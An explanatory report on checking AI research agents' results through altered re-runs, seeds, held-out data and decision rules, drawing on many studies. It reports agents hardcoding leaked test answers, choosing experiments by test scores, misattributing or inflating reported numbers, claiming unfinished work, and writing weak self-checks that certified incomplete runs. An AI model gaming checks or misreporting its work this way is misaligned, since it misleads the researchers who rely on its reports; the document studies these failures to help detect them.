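# Checking AI-generated research results by re-running the code under changed conditions

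## What re-running an AI system's code can and cannot show

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results. Its artifacts are the code, data, logs and trained models it leaves behind. Such systems already work faster than people can read. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running and another whose papers cost about $15 each. Anyone who has the artifacts can easily run the code again and see whether it produces the same numbers. This check is worth doing, but it establishes less than it seems to.

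Suppose an agent is asked to improve a spam filter. The existing filter is the baseline, the simpler or older method used for comparison. It sorts 880 of 1,000 test messages correctly, or 88.0%. The agent reports 92.0% for its new filter. A colleague downloads the code, runs it and also gets 92.0%.

The claim that the new filter is better can still be false. The filter may crash on 60 messages with attachments, which the scoring script silently skips. Then 865 correct answers out of the remaining 940 make 92.0%, while 865 out of the full 1,000 make 86.5%, which is worse than the baseline. Or 200 of the test messages may also have been in the training data with their labels, so the filter could classify them by memorisation. Or the code and data may be sound, but the agent tuned the filter to one month of easily recognised spam, and its advantage would disappear on better-disguised spam. The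 colleague gets 92.0% in each case because the download contains the same bug, duplicated messages or month of easy spam.

The colleague did a plain re-run, which means running the agent's code again on the same inputs and settings. An altered re-run also uses the agent's code but changes one or more conditions, meaning anything about the task that someone can change. Counting all 1,000 messages and running the filter on next month's mail are both altered re-runs. Next month's mail is also held-out data, which is data that neither the agent nor its method could use or be scored on during development. The result to compare across runs is the gain, which is the method's score minus the baseline's score under the same condition. The gain is 4.0 points in the agent's report and −1.5 points when the script counts every message.

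Some checks are weaker than a plain re-run because they don't run the experiment again. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which presents a tool for testing research claims, warns that replaying stored evidence checks only a recorded computation.

### Passing a test and supporting a claim

Programmers have good reason to trust code that passes its tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains why that trust only partly extends to research code. In a standard software benchmark, an agent receives a bug report from a real project, and its fix is checked with hidden tests that people wrote before the agent started. The tests run in a fixed software environment, return pass or fail, and are meant to catch fixes that look right but are wrong.

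The target for a research result is a number in a paper, and an accuracy of 0.91 is correct only for a particular data split, preprocessing chain, definition of accuracy and seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The paper may leave out any of these. There is also no built-in test to reject a faulty implementation that happens to produce a result close to the published one. Showing that the code runs therefore establishes less than showing that it produces the paper's number, and producing that number doesn't establish that the paper's claim is true.

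Ding and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap and measured part of it. Of 24 runnable research systems whose publications they annotated in full, 83% release code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to repeat a run. The sample is small and centres on machine learning, so the percentages are rough. If an agent swaps the assigned task for an easier one without reporting it, the code still runs, and a reviewer can detect the swap only by comparing the work with a target that someone wrote down beforehand. An agent that invents a number can also leave plausible code, and a reviewer needs a logged run with a known seed to show that no experiment produced that number.

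*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, what a tool runs (a script, a simulation or a formal theorem) and the verdict the tool returns. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is right for the script, but not that the script tests the claim. In the spam example, the claim concerns all mail, but the script measures accuracy only on mail that did not crash the filter, so the verdict of 92.0% is correct only for that mail. Asking a second AI system for its opinion may not help, since two systems that misread the claim in the same way will agree.

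Eigner and colleagues propose perturbation tests as one remedy. The tester changes a single assumption, constant or data item and runs the check again to see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same when the item should matter, the check never used that item. An unchanged result is therefore sometimes a sign of a problem. For example, a spam filter that still scores 92.0% after someone scrambles its training labels is getting the answers from somewhere it shouldn't.

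### Reproduction and replication

Scientists were classifying such checks well before research agents existed. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) provides a widely applicable scheme. It uses "reproducibility" for checks on the same data and "replicability" for checks on new data, and divides the two into five types in total.

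| Type | What the checker does | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Computational reproducibility | Runs the original code | Same |
| Recreate reproducibility | Rebuilds the analysis from the paper, usually without the code | Same data or same source |
| Robustness reproducibility | Tries other reasonable analytical choices | Same |
| Direct replicability | Repeats the original design and analysis | New |
| Conceptual replicability | Tests the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis | New |

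A plain re-run tests computational reproducibility, which is often more than a formality. Dreber and Johannesson describe a 1986 attempt to reproduce 54 macroeconomics papers, in which the checkers obtained data and code for nine and could reproduce the results of two. Repeating a study with new data is a stricter test. A 2015 project repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had originally reported a statistically significant effect, and 35 of the repetitions found one in the same direction.

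Rebuilding the analysis from the paper is useful because a second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake with the attachments. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI agents do this for 48 social-science papers, using the original data and a description of the methods but no code or results. For the three best agents, the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. Most of the errors came from papers that described their methods incompletely, so a failed rebuild does not by itself show that the original result is wrong. A successful rebuild can still miss errors in the data, because it would use the same 200 duplicated spam messages.

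Altered re-runs fall into several rows of the table. Using a different scoring rule on the same data tests robustness, and using the same method on fresh data is a direct replication. The scheme comes from economics, and some changes, such as switching to a model ten times larger, have no obvious row in it. The closest fit for the larger model is one of Dreber and Johannesson's subdivisions of replication, which are based on whether the new data come from the same population, a similar one or a different one.

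### What can change between runs

The conditions below are ordered roughly by how much the new task differs from the one the agent reported on, from least to most.

| Condition | Example for the spam filter | Error the change can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Train again from another random start | A lucky run |
| Inputs | New messages from the same mailbox | Leaked or memorised answers |
| Measuring code | A scoring script by another programmer | Bugs in the scoring, or a score the agent found a way to inflate |
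| Difficulty or physical setting | Better-disguised spam | Tuning to one easy case |
| Dataset | Mail from other companies | Reliance on quirks of one collection |
| Model size | A much larger language model inside the filter | A gain that exists only because the small model was weak |

A failure near the top of the table is more damaging than one near the bottom. If a gain disappears under a new seed, the agent never had evidence for it, whereas a gain that disappears on a much larger model may still be real at the original size, and the agent's mistake was to claim more than that. Whether a change is a fair test therefore depends on how broadly the claim was meant to apply.

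Changing the random seed can be enough to reverse a result. *Phantom Gains* (2026) audits methods for training language models on their own answers. One method, based on majority votes, raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. The run with the first seed used a larger set of problems, but the reversal remained when all three seeds were compared on the same 175 problems. Another method in the audit gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Someone who re-ran the code with only the first seed would have concluded that both methods work.

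*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of leaked answers from a working product. The researchers asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that identifies Quran verses in noisy speech transcripts. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour and kept any change that lowered an error score. Codex finished with an average error of 0.007, about a tenth of Claude's 0.078. Re-running the code unchanged would have confirmed this lead, but the final programs showed that much of it came from answers written into the code. Codex had put between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each of its programs, and one program contained a lookup from a single garbled transcript to its answer. The scoring script had printed the expected verses after every miss, and the agents were scored on the same recordings they were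 working on.

The team then ran both agents again with 107 of the 258 recordings held out, the expected answers hidden, and a notice that memorising would not help. The hardcoded answers disappeared, and Codex lost its lead. On the held-out recordings it averaged 0.251 and Claude averaged 0.121, where lower is better. Almost all of Codex's deficit came from one recording that was not a recitation, which one program failed to reject. With that part of the score set aside, Codex was ahead, 0.085 to 0.121. Its original score had therefore reflected both a sound method and memorised answers. The team changed several things at once, including how it isolated the runs, and cannot say which of them stopped the memorising.

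### Why machine-generated results need this more

Anyone who tries many variants and reports the best one slightly overstates how good it is, because its score is partly luck that won't carry over to new data. This upward bias is called the selection effect. If 30 variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 30 will on average appear about two points better than the baseline. People have always been able to make this mistake, but the agents in the recitation study had an hour to run up to 30 experiments and were told to keep whatever scored best. A plain re-run repeats only the winning variant, so it also reproduces the part of the score that came from luck.

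*cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on measuring the speed of agents that operate computers, gives an extreme example of overfitting in an appendix. A coding agent searched for a way to choose 32 of 107 tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent could see its prediction error on six models but not on a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00, so the whole improvement was specific to the six models the agent could see.

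*AIRA_2* (2026) treats the same gap as a main obstacle to automated research. In earlier experiments on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked their final entry by its test score instead of the validation score that guided their search. The paper attributes this to agents inflating the scores they report themselves and using the same validation data both to improve their entries and to choose among them.

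Choosing by test score does not solve the problem for a research paper, because the held-out data then no longer provide an independent test. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that two open-source "AI scientist" systems did this. Neither system trained on test data, but each used test-set results to choose which experiments to write up, and favoured runs with strong test scores even where training or validation results were weak. The finished paper gives little sign of this. An automated auditor that read only the paper judged whether the work was flawed with 51% accuracy, which is about chance, and reached 74% when it also had the logs and code. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that telling an agent what to believe beforehand was enough to pull its conclusions in that direction, even without an instruction to cheat.

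Agents also accept weak evidence for their findings. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated financial returns, including 110 samples that contained nothing to predict. The agents reported a successful forecast in 16% to 44% of those samples, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which required significance at the 5% level after correcting for every model tried, lowered the rate to between 0% and 3% for the three commercial agents. It also made them miss real signals, and one agent's detection rate fell from 59% to 6%. Better instructions can therefore reduce false findings, but they do not replace an outside check.

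Agents that search for high-scoring models do not always overfit the validation data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents search for good models on eight datasets, then gave a shorthand summary of about 32 tokens to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation scores. The fresh agent largely matched the original performance, so the search had found general recipes and little that was peculiar to the validation set. When the searching agents could open the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and fresh agents could not recover the advantage. The main result probably differs from that of the task-picking search because Bertran and colleagues scored their agents on thousands of examples that the agents could not normally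 open, whereas the task-picking search used only six models, few enough to fit almost exactly.

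## How to design and score a re-run under changed conditions

A re-run under changed conditions almost always gives a different number from the original run, so the checker has to decide beforehand which differences would count against the claim. The procedure below assumes the task has a score. If nobody knows the right answer, the checker can instead test relations that should hold between outputs.

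### The procedure

1. Write down the scope of the claim. "The new filter beats the old one on English office mail" is testable. "The new filter is better" is not, because nobody can tell which failures would refute it. If the agent's report is vague, the checker picks a reading and records it.
2. Choose new conditions inside that scope, and change one at a time.
3. Freeze the method and list what may still be retuned. Some settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), usually need adjusting for a new task. The list names these settings and gives the number of trials allowed, which should be about the same for the method and the baseline.
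4. Run the baseline under the same new condition. Run both again under the original condition too, with new seeds, because the agent may have reported a lucky score.
5. Use several seeds for every arm, meaning every combination of a method and a condition.
6. Fix the decision rule before looking at any results. One possible rule is that the claim survives if the whole 95% interval for the new gain lies above half the original gain, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and otherwise stays undecided.

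Running the original condition again helps distinguish the effect of the new condition from other problems, such as a broken installation. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that tries alternative analyses of published findings. The agent does this only for findings it has already fully reproduced, and it runs the unchanged analysis alongside each alternative. The numbers from the unchanged run don't have to match the original exactly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) sorts re-runs into identical, consistent (different numbers that support the same conclusion) and failed. A consistent result is enough to proceed with the changed condition.

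The decision rule has to be set first because an agent can usually find an analysis that gives the answer it was asked for. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One was told to link higher vitamin D to less depression and found a statistically significant link. The other was told to find no link and found none. Both used defensible methods. Fa and Culjak conclude that every agent-made claim should come with serious attempts to refute it, since agents have made such attempts easy to make. However, an agent trying to refute a result has the same freedom as one trying to support it, so the rule must apply to both. The instructions in *From Prose to Properties*, for example, forbid an agent to swap the metric, drop a baseline or loosen the decision rule after a failure.

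### Gain and retained gain

The two quantities to report are:

gain = method's score − baseline's score, under the same condition

retained gain = gain under the altered condition ÷ gain under the original condition

Suppose two methods, A and B, do equally well on a simple task, and a checker then runs both on a hard one.

| | Simple task | Hard task | Gain, simple | Gain, hard | Retained gain |
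|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 | | | |
| Method A | 72 | 41 | 12 | 1 | 1/12 |
| Method B | 72 | 52 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

A's raw score falls by 31 points and B's by 20. The baseline also falls by 20, so the harder task accounts for all of B's drop. A's lead over the baseline has collapsed to almost nothing. Someone who looked only at the raw scores would conclude that both methods had failed.

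Retained gain depends on the scale. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, B removes 12 of the baseline's 40 errors on the simple task (30%) and 12 of its 60 errors on the hard task (20%). B keeps all of its gain in points but only two thirds of its gain measured as the share of errors removed. Either scale is valid, but the checker should choose one before the run. Retained gain becomes meaningless when the original gain is close to zero, so it is best to report the gains in points as well.

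### Adding the uncertainty

Suppose that each score in the table is an average over five seeds, and that scores within an arm have a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% interval for a gain, a range calculated so that it would contain the true gain in 95% of repeated experiments, is then

gain ± 2.31 × 3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = gain ± 4.4

The factor 2.31 comes from the t distribution, which allows for having estimated the standard deviation from few runs. A change in gain involves four averages instead of two, so its interval is wider:

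change ± 2.12 × 3 × √(4/5) = change ± 5.7

A's gain fell by 11 ± 5.7 points, which is more than seed noise would explain. Its remaining gain is 1 ± 4.4 points, an interval of −3.4 to 5.4 that includes zero. Step 6 sets the threshold at half the original gain, which is 6 points. A fails because its whole interval is below the threshold, while B survives because its interval, 7.6 to 16.4, is entirely above it. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on a measured gain. Fieller's method, a standard method for ratios, accounts for this. With it, the fraction of the original gain retained is between −0.26 and 0.45 for A and between 0.61 and 1.65 for B. A is still below 0.5 and B still above it, so the verdicts don't change.

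The change in B's gain is 0 ± 5.7, so B may have lost almost half of its gain. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains how to support a claim of "no change". Before the re-run, the checker sets a margin below which a difference would not matter, and then declares the results equivalent only if the whole 90% interval falls within it. B's 90% interval is ±4.7, so B would fail this test with a margin of 3 points. The paper's example compared two training methods with two runs each, which gave about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within the chosen margin. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs each.

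The number of seeds needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

seeds per arm ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training language models by reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Detecting a change in gain takes twice as many seeds per arm as detecting a gain of the same size, because it compares four noisy averages instead of two. With the standard deviation of 3 in the example, a checker would need about 8 seeds per arm to detect the loss of half of a 12-point gain, and 32 to detect the loss of a quarter.

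Few checkers know the standard deviation in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating it with a pilot of about ten seeds. A pilot can easily underestimate it, so Knopov and Shvai recommend using a cautious upper estimate in the formula. Pairing can also reduce the number of runs needed. If the method and the baseline use the same seed and data split, the checker can subtract one score from the other within each pair, which removes the noise common to both. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) bases its test on these differences because many studies have only about three seeds.

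### Test the change in the gain

A common mistake is to test the gain separately under each condition and conclude that the method broke because only the first gain is statistically significant. Suppose a third invented method gains 5 ± 4.4 points on the simple task and 4 ± 4.4 on the hard one. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between the gains is only 1 ± 5.7 points, which is no evidence that the gain is smaller on the hard task.

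The gap can be much wider and still mean little. The blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* compares an estimate of 25 with an estimate of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them, 15 with a standard error of 14, is not significant. Fa and Culjak's two agents similarly drew opposite conclusions from compatible numbers. The first estimated that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower. The second agent's interval, converted to the same units, runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate.

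Researchers often compare two effects without directly testing the difference between them. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently, and found that researchers had tested that difference only 29% of the time. A re-run involves the same kind of comparison, between two conditions instead of two sexes.

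### What should vary between runs

An interval covers only the sources of variation that changed between runs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured these sources on five tasks, ranging from image classification to predicting how protein fragments bind, by changing one source at a time and training 200 models for each. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variance. Changing the random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for good settings caused about as much as changing the starting weights. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) also found that a new data split changed scores more than a new model seed did.

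Many papers vary only the starting weights between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this adds little precision. On the task where it helped most, averaging up to 100 such runs was about as precise as averaging two complete repetitions, each with new data, new starting weights and a new search for settings. Varying everything except the search was much better, and 100 runs took 21 hours this way, compared with 1,070 hours when the search was repeated each time. A checker who can do only a few runs should therefore vary as many things between them as the claim allows.

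The largest source of variance differs between experiments. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that training contributed roughly twice as much variance as the choice of test questions. Sampling one source more cannot replace sampling another. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared agents with and without memory in a simulated grid world. Detecting a 5-point difference on the fixed test maps took 43 seeds, and testing each trained agent three times instead of once reduced this only to 36. Estimating the difference to within 5 points took 21 seeds for those maps but 178 for maps in general, because there were only 64 maps to learn from. All of these runs start from finished code, so they leave out the variation between a research agent's attempts.

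A single run per arm is too little to judge reliably whether a method beats its baseline. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated such comparisons and found false improvements about 10% of the time, while about 75% of real improvements were missed. They suggest making many paired runs instead and counting how often the method beats the baseline. They accept an improvement if the confidence interval for that share starts above 50% and ends above 75%. This reduced false improvements to about 5% and misses to about 30%. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate computers, reports that its most distinctive claim failed when repeated with five seeds. The rate at which the trained agent made a particular click was 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 across the five runs.

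### The selection effect

If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 30 variants that are no better than the baseline will look about 2 points better on average. The best of 100 will look about 2.5 points better, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. On a fresh run, the selected variant's expected gain is zero. The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of variants, and is already 1.8 points for the best of 16.

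Usually some variants really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, set out the standard result for this case. If true gains vary between variants with standard deviation *s*, and measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation *e*, then the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

s² ÷ (s² + e²)

With both equal to 1 point, the best of 100 variants appears about 3.5 points better than average but is actually about 1.8 points better. Its retained gain on a fresh run would be about half, even if the task were unchanged. A checker who divided the new gain by the agent's reported gain would blame the new condition for this loss, so step 4 measures the original gain again.

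A re-run has to change whatever might have made the original result lucky. If the best-scoring version had a lucky seed, new seeds are enough. If it happened to suit the test questions, it will score well on them with any seed, and only new questions will reveal the problem. Hu and Tang measured this second kind of luck by having language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. When versions were compared on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

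An inflated gain can still be partly real. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing program that improves instructions automatically. With 16 questions for selection, it appeared to gain 38.8 points at classifying questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. On sorting banking queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2, which was within the noise. In the self-rewriting runs, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

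*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a paper on a self-improving detector of faked medical images, contains an example of a lucky seed. Its best configuration scored 87.0 with one seed, but two further seeds gave 76.5 and 74.5. The paper reports that the average of all three, 79.3, was no better than a control that did no learning. That average is still biased upward because it includes the run that was picked for its high score. The two new runs average 75.5, about 4 points below the control.

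Developers can reduce the selection effect during the search itself. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent that learns from one part of the data and searches using scores from a second part. Its final entry is chosen on a third part that played no role in the search. They concluded from their experiments that the "overfitting" in earlier work on such agents came from noisy evaluation, not from memorised data. Bertran and colleagues instead told agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

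### Collapses that mislead

A gain can vanish in a re-run because the new task leaves no room for it, even if the claim is true. If a task is so hard that every method scores at chance, every gain is zero (a floor effect). If the baseline already scores 97 out of 100, no method can gain more than 3 points (a ceiling effect). GEPA had a real gain of 19 points on question types but no gain on a set of school mathematics problems. The model already solved 95% of those problems, so the result is weak evidence against GEPA. A checker can guard against both effects by picking a difficulty at which the baseline scores in the middle of the range, and by including a method already known to work. If the known method shows no gain either, the task cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

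Unequal tuning can make a new method look better or worse than it is. For example, papers on newer optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Using identical settings for every optimizer is also unfair. Lion, one of the newer optimizers, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step) of about 0.6, while AdamW's best value was about 0.1, so a re-run that used AdamW's value for both would have made Lion look worse than it is. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) therefore recommends giving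 the method and the baseline comparable tuning budgets.

When a re-run changes several conditions at once, nobody can tell which one removed the gain. Ding and colleagues make the same point about research agents that change a method, a dataset and a setting together and then credit the method with the improvement. The remedy is to change each condition alone and then, if the budget allows, change them together. Otherwise a disagreement can be hard to settle. Wen and colleagues ranked the optimizer Muon above another called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse at about the same time. Wen and colleagues suspect the main reason is batch size, the amount of text per training step, which was at least four times larger in their experiments. But the two teams also tuned differently, so this remains a conjecture.

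Finally, the re-run may test conditions that the original claim did not cover. With every optimizer properly tuned, Wen and colleagues found that the fastest ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The advantage shrank from 40% to 10%, a retained gain of one quarter. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train large models, but it does not show that the earlier measurements were wrong. The original paper on Soap, another of the fast optimizers, tested models only up to 0.6 billion parameters, and an influential paper on Muon tested only one ratio of training data to model size.

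Later work also changed the explanation for the shrinking advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of the weights constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW with this rule, but only about 10% faster with ordinary weight decay. Speed was measured by how much training data each optimizer needed to reach the same result.

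## Papers whose numbers do not match their own code and logs

A checker should compare the reported number with the agent's own code and logs before re-running the code under changed conditions. This comparison needs no new experiment, and the result of an altered re-run is hard to interpret without it.

Suppose the agent reports that its spam filter averaged 92.0% over five seeds, against 88.0% for the baseline. According to the logs, one seed reached 92.0% and the average of all five was 89.0%. A checker then runs both filters on next month's mail and gets 89.0% and 88.0%. Going by the report, the gain seems to have shrunk from 4 points to 1 because of the new mail, but according to the logs it was 1 point on the original mail too. Rerunning the original condition would also reveal the misreported average, but it would take five more training runs.

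A mismatch between the described method and the code causes a similar problem. If the paper describes a filter that reads attachments but the code skips them, every re-run tests a different filter from the one in the paper.

### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, suggests that papers' numbers often do not match their own code and logs. For the benchmark, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each would have to meet to succeed. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

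Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, which made 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the full list of conditions and no time limit. It had to hand in a paper, the code behind it and the execution logs. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, then graded the submission on three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims. For example, numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.
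- **Completeness:** the paper, code and required records are all there.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's criteria for success.

For each condition the judge answered a list of detailed questions, and a submission passed only if every answer was satisfactory.

None of the 135 submissions passed all three conditions. On integrity, 114 failed, all but one were incomplete, and none met the scientist's criteria. The 21 that passed on integrity came from three agents: GPT-6-Astra (11), GPT-5.6-Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). A submission had to satisfy every integrity item to pass, which accounts for some of the integrity failures. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, the same three agents had 31 passes. The other six agents still had none, because on average they satisfied only 54% to 67% of the items.

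The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many submissions had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. The agents had received the rules in advance, so hidden requirements did not cause these failures.

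Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions by hand and found that in 58 the agent had accepted a weak check of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script covered only one size. The model then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. In another case, GLM-5.3 read a requirement for 64 image filters but used 16 because the full run looked too slow, then certified the experiment based on the smaller run.

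The first of these errors would be easy to miss in a re-run because the launch script, logs and completion report are all consistent. Only the original plan shows that something is missing.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge graded the paper, the code and the logs. Lee and colleagues do not describe it running the agents' code, and it had little time to repeat experiments. Grading all 135 submissions took 63 hours, under half an hour each, while producing them took 1,943 hours, more than 14 hours each. An integrity pass therefore means only that the judge found the records consistent with the paper. A person or an auditing agent would have to run the code to check whether it produces the logged numbers again.

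To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists who wrote the original papers to review anonymised follow-ups by three of the agents. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a follow-up had met its goal. The scientists also raised 133 weaknesses of the kind they would mention in a peer review. The grading questions covered 94% of these, and the judge's answers matched the scientists' views on 83% of those covered. Agreement on scientific quality and impact was lower, at 64%.

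This is good evidence that the judge can identify whether a follow-up reached its goal, but weaker evidence for the figure of 114, because Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists whether each paper matched its logs. The judge graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them. The reported results use a majority of the four verdicts, which removes some of this inconsistency.

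GPT-6-Astra also had a conflict of interest, since it graded its own submissions and came first. In a companion study, *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again with the same questions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6, and the two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both found the fewest violations in the work of OpenAI's agents, so favouritism is unlikely to be the whole reason for those agents' lead. The number of failures is less certain, because it depends on how strict the judge is.

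### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that does not match its source may be invented, or it may be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 matched the result that the paper described, and 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear for any result. After correction for how the sample was drawn, numbers that appeared only for a different experiment, metric or run made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

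One agent reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the closest value in its files was a standard deviation from another run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's. Others presented the result from one seed as the average over several, as in the spam example. The last two kinds of error are especially harmful to a re-run because they change the original gain the checker is comparing against.

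Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a major problem and that numbers with no source are the minority. The second conclusion is less certain than it appears from the percentages. An agent's files can contain thousands of values, so an invented number may match one of them by accident. When the researchers created false numbers by slightly shifting reported ones, 88% of the false numbers also matched something in the files. They would therefore usually have put an invented number in the same category as a misattributed one. Specific cases, such as a baseline's score reported under the new method's name, are better evidence of misattribution than the overall share.

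The same experiment shows why searching the files for a reported number is a poor check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does it more carefully:

1. It extracts each decimal number from the paper, along with the surrounding words or table labels.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how many words the paper's description shares with the entry's label and file name.
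4. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different, false values.
5. It certifies the number only if the word match is good enough and the real value scores higher than all the false ones.

For example, one agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The program certified it because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another agent reported 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

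The program certified 85 of the hand-checked numbers, and 78 of those were correct. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so it is much less useful for finding errors. A language model given the same evidence as the human checkers accepted far more of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program can therefore clear part of a paper automatically, but a person still has to check the rest.

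Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the submissions. The table compares its results with the official judge's.

| Agent | Integrity passes (of 15) | Integrity items satisfied | Numbers the program certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
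| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored well with the judge but poorly with the program, possibly because the judge had only two or three questions per submission about tracing numbers and may have checked only a few headline results. The last column reflects how easy the files are to match as well as honesty. The program finds only about a third of traceable numbers overall, so GPT-6-Astra's rate of 76% means that its files were unusually easy to match. Clear labels in the result files would produce part of that advantage even if every agent reported equally faithfully.

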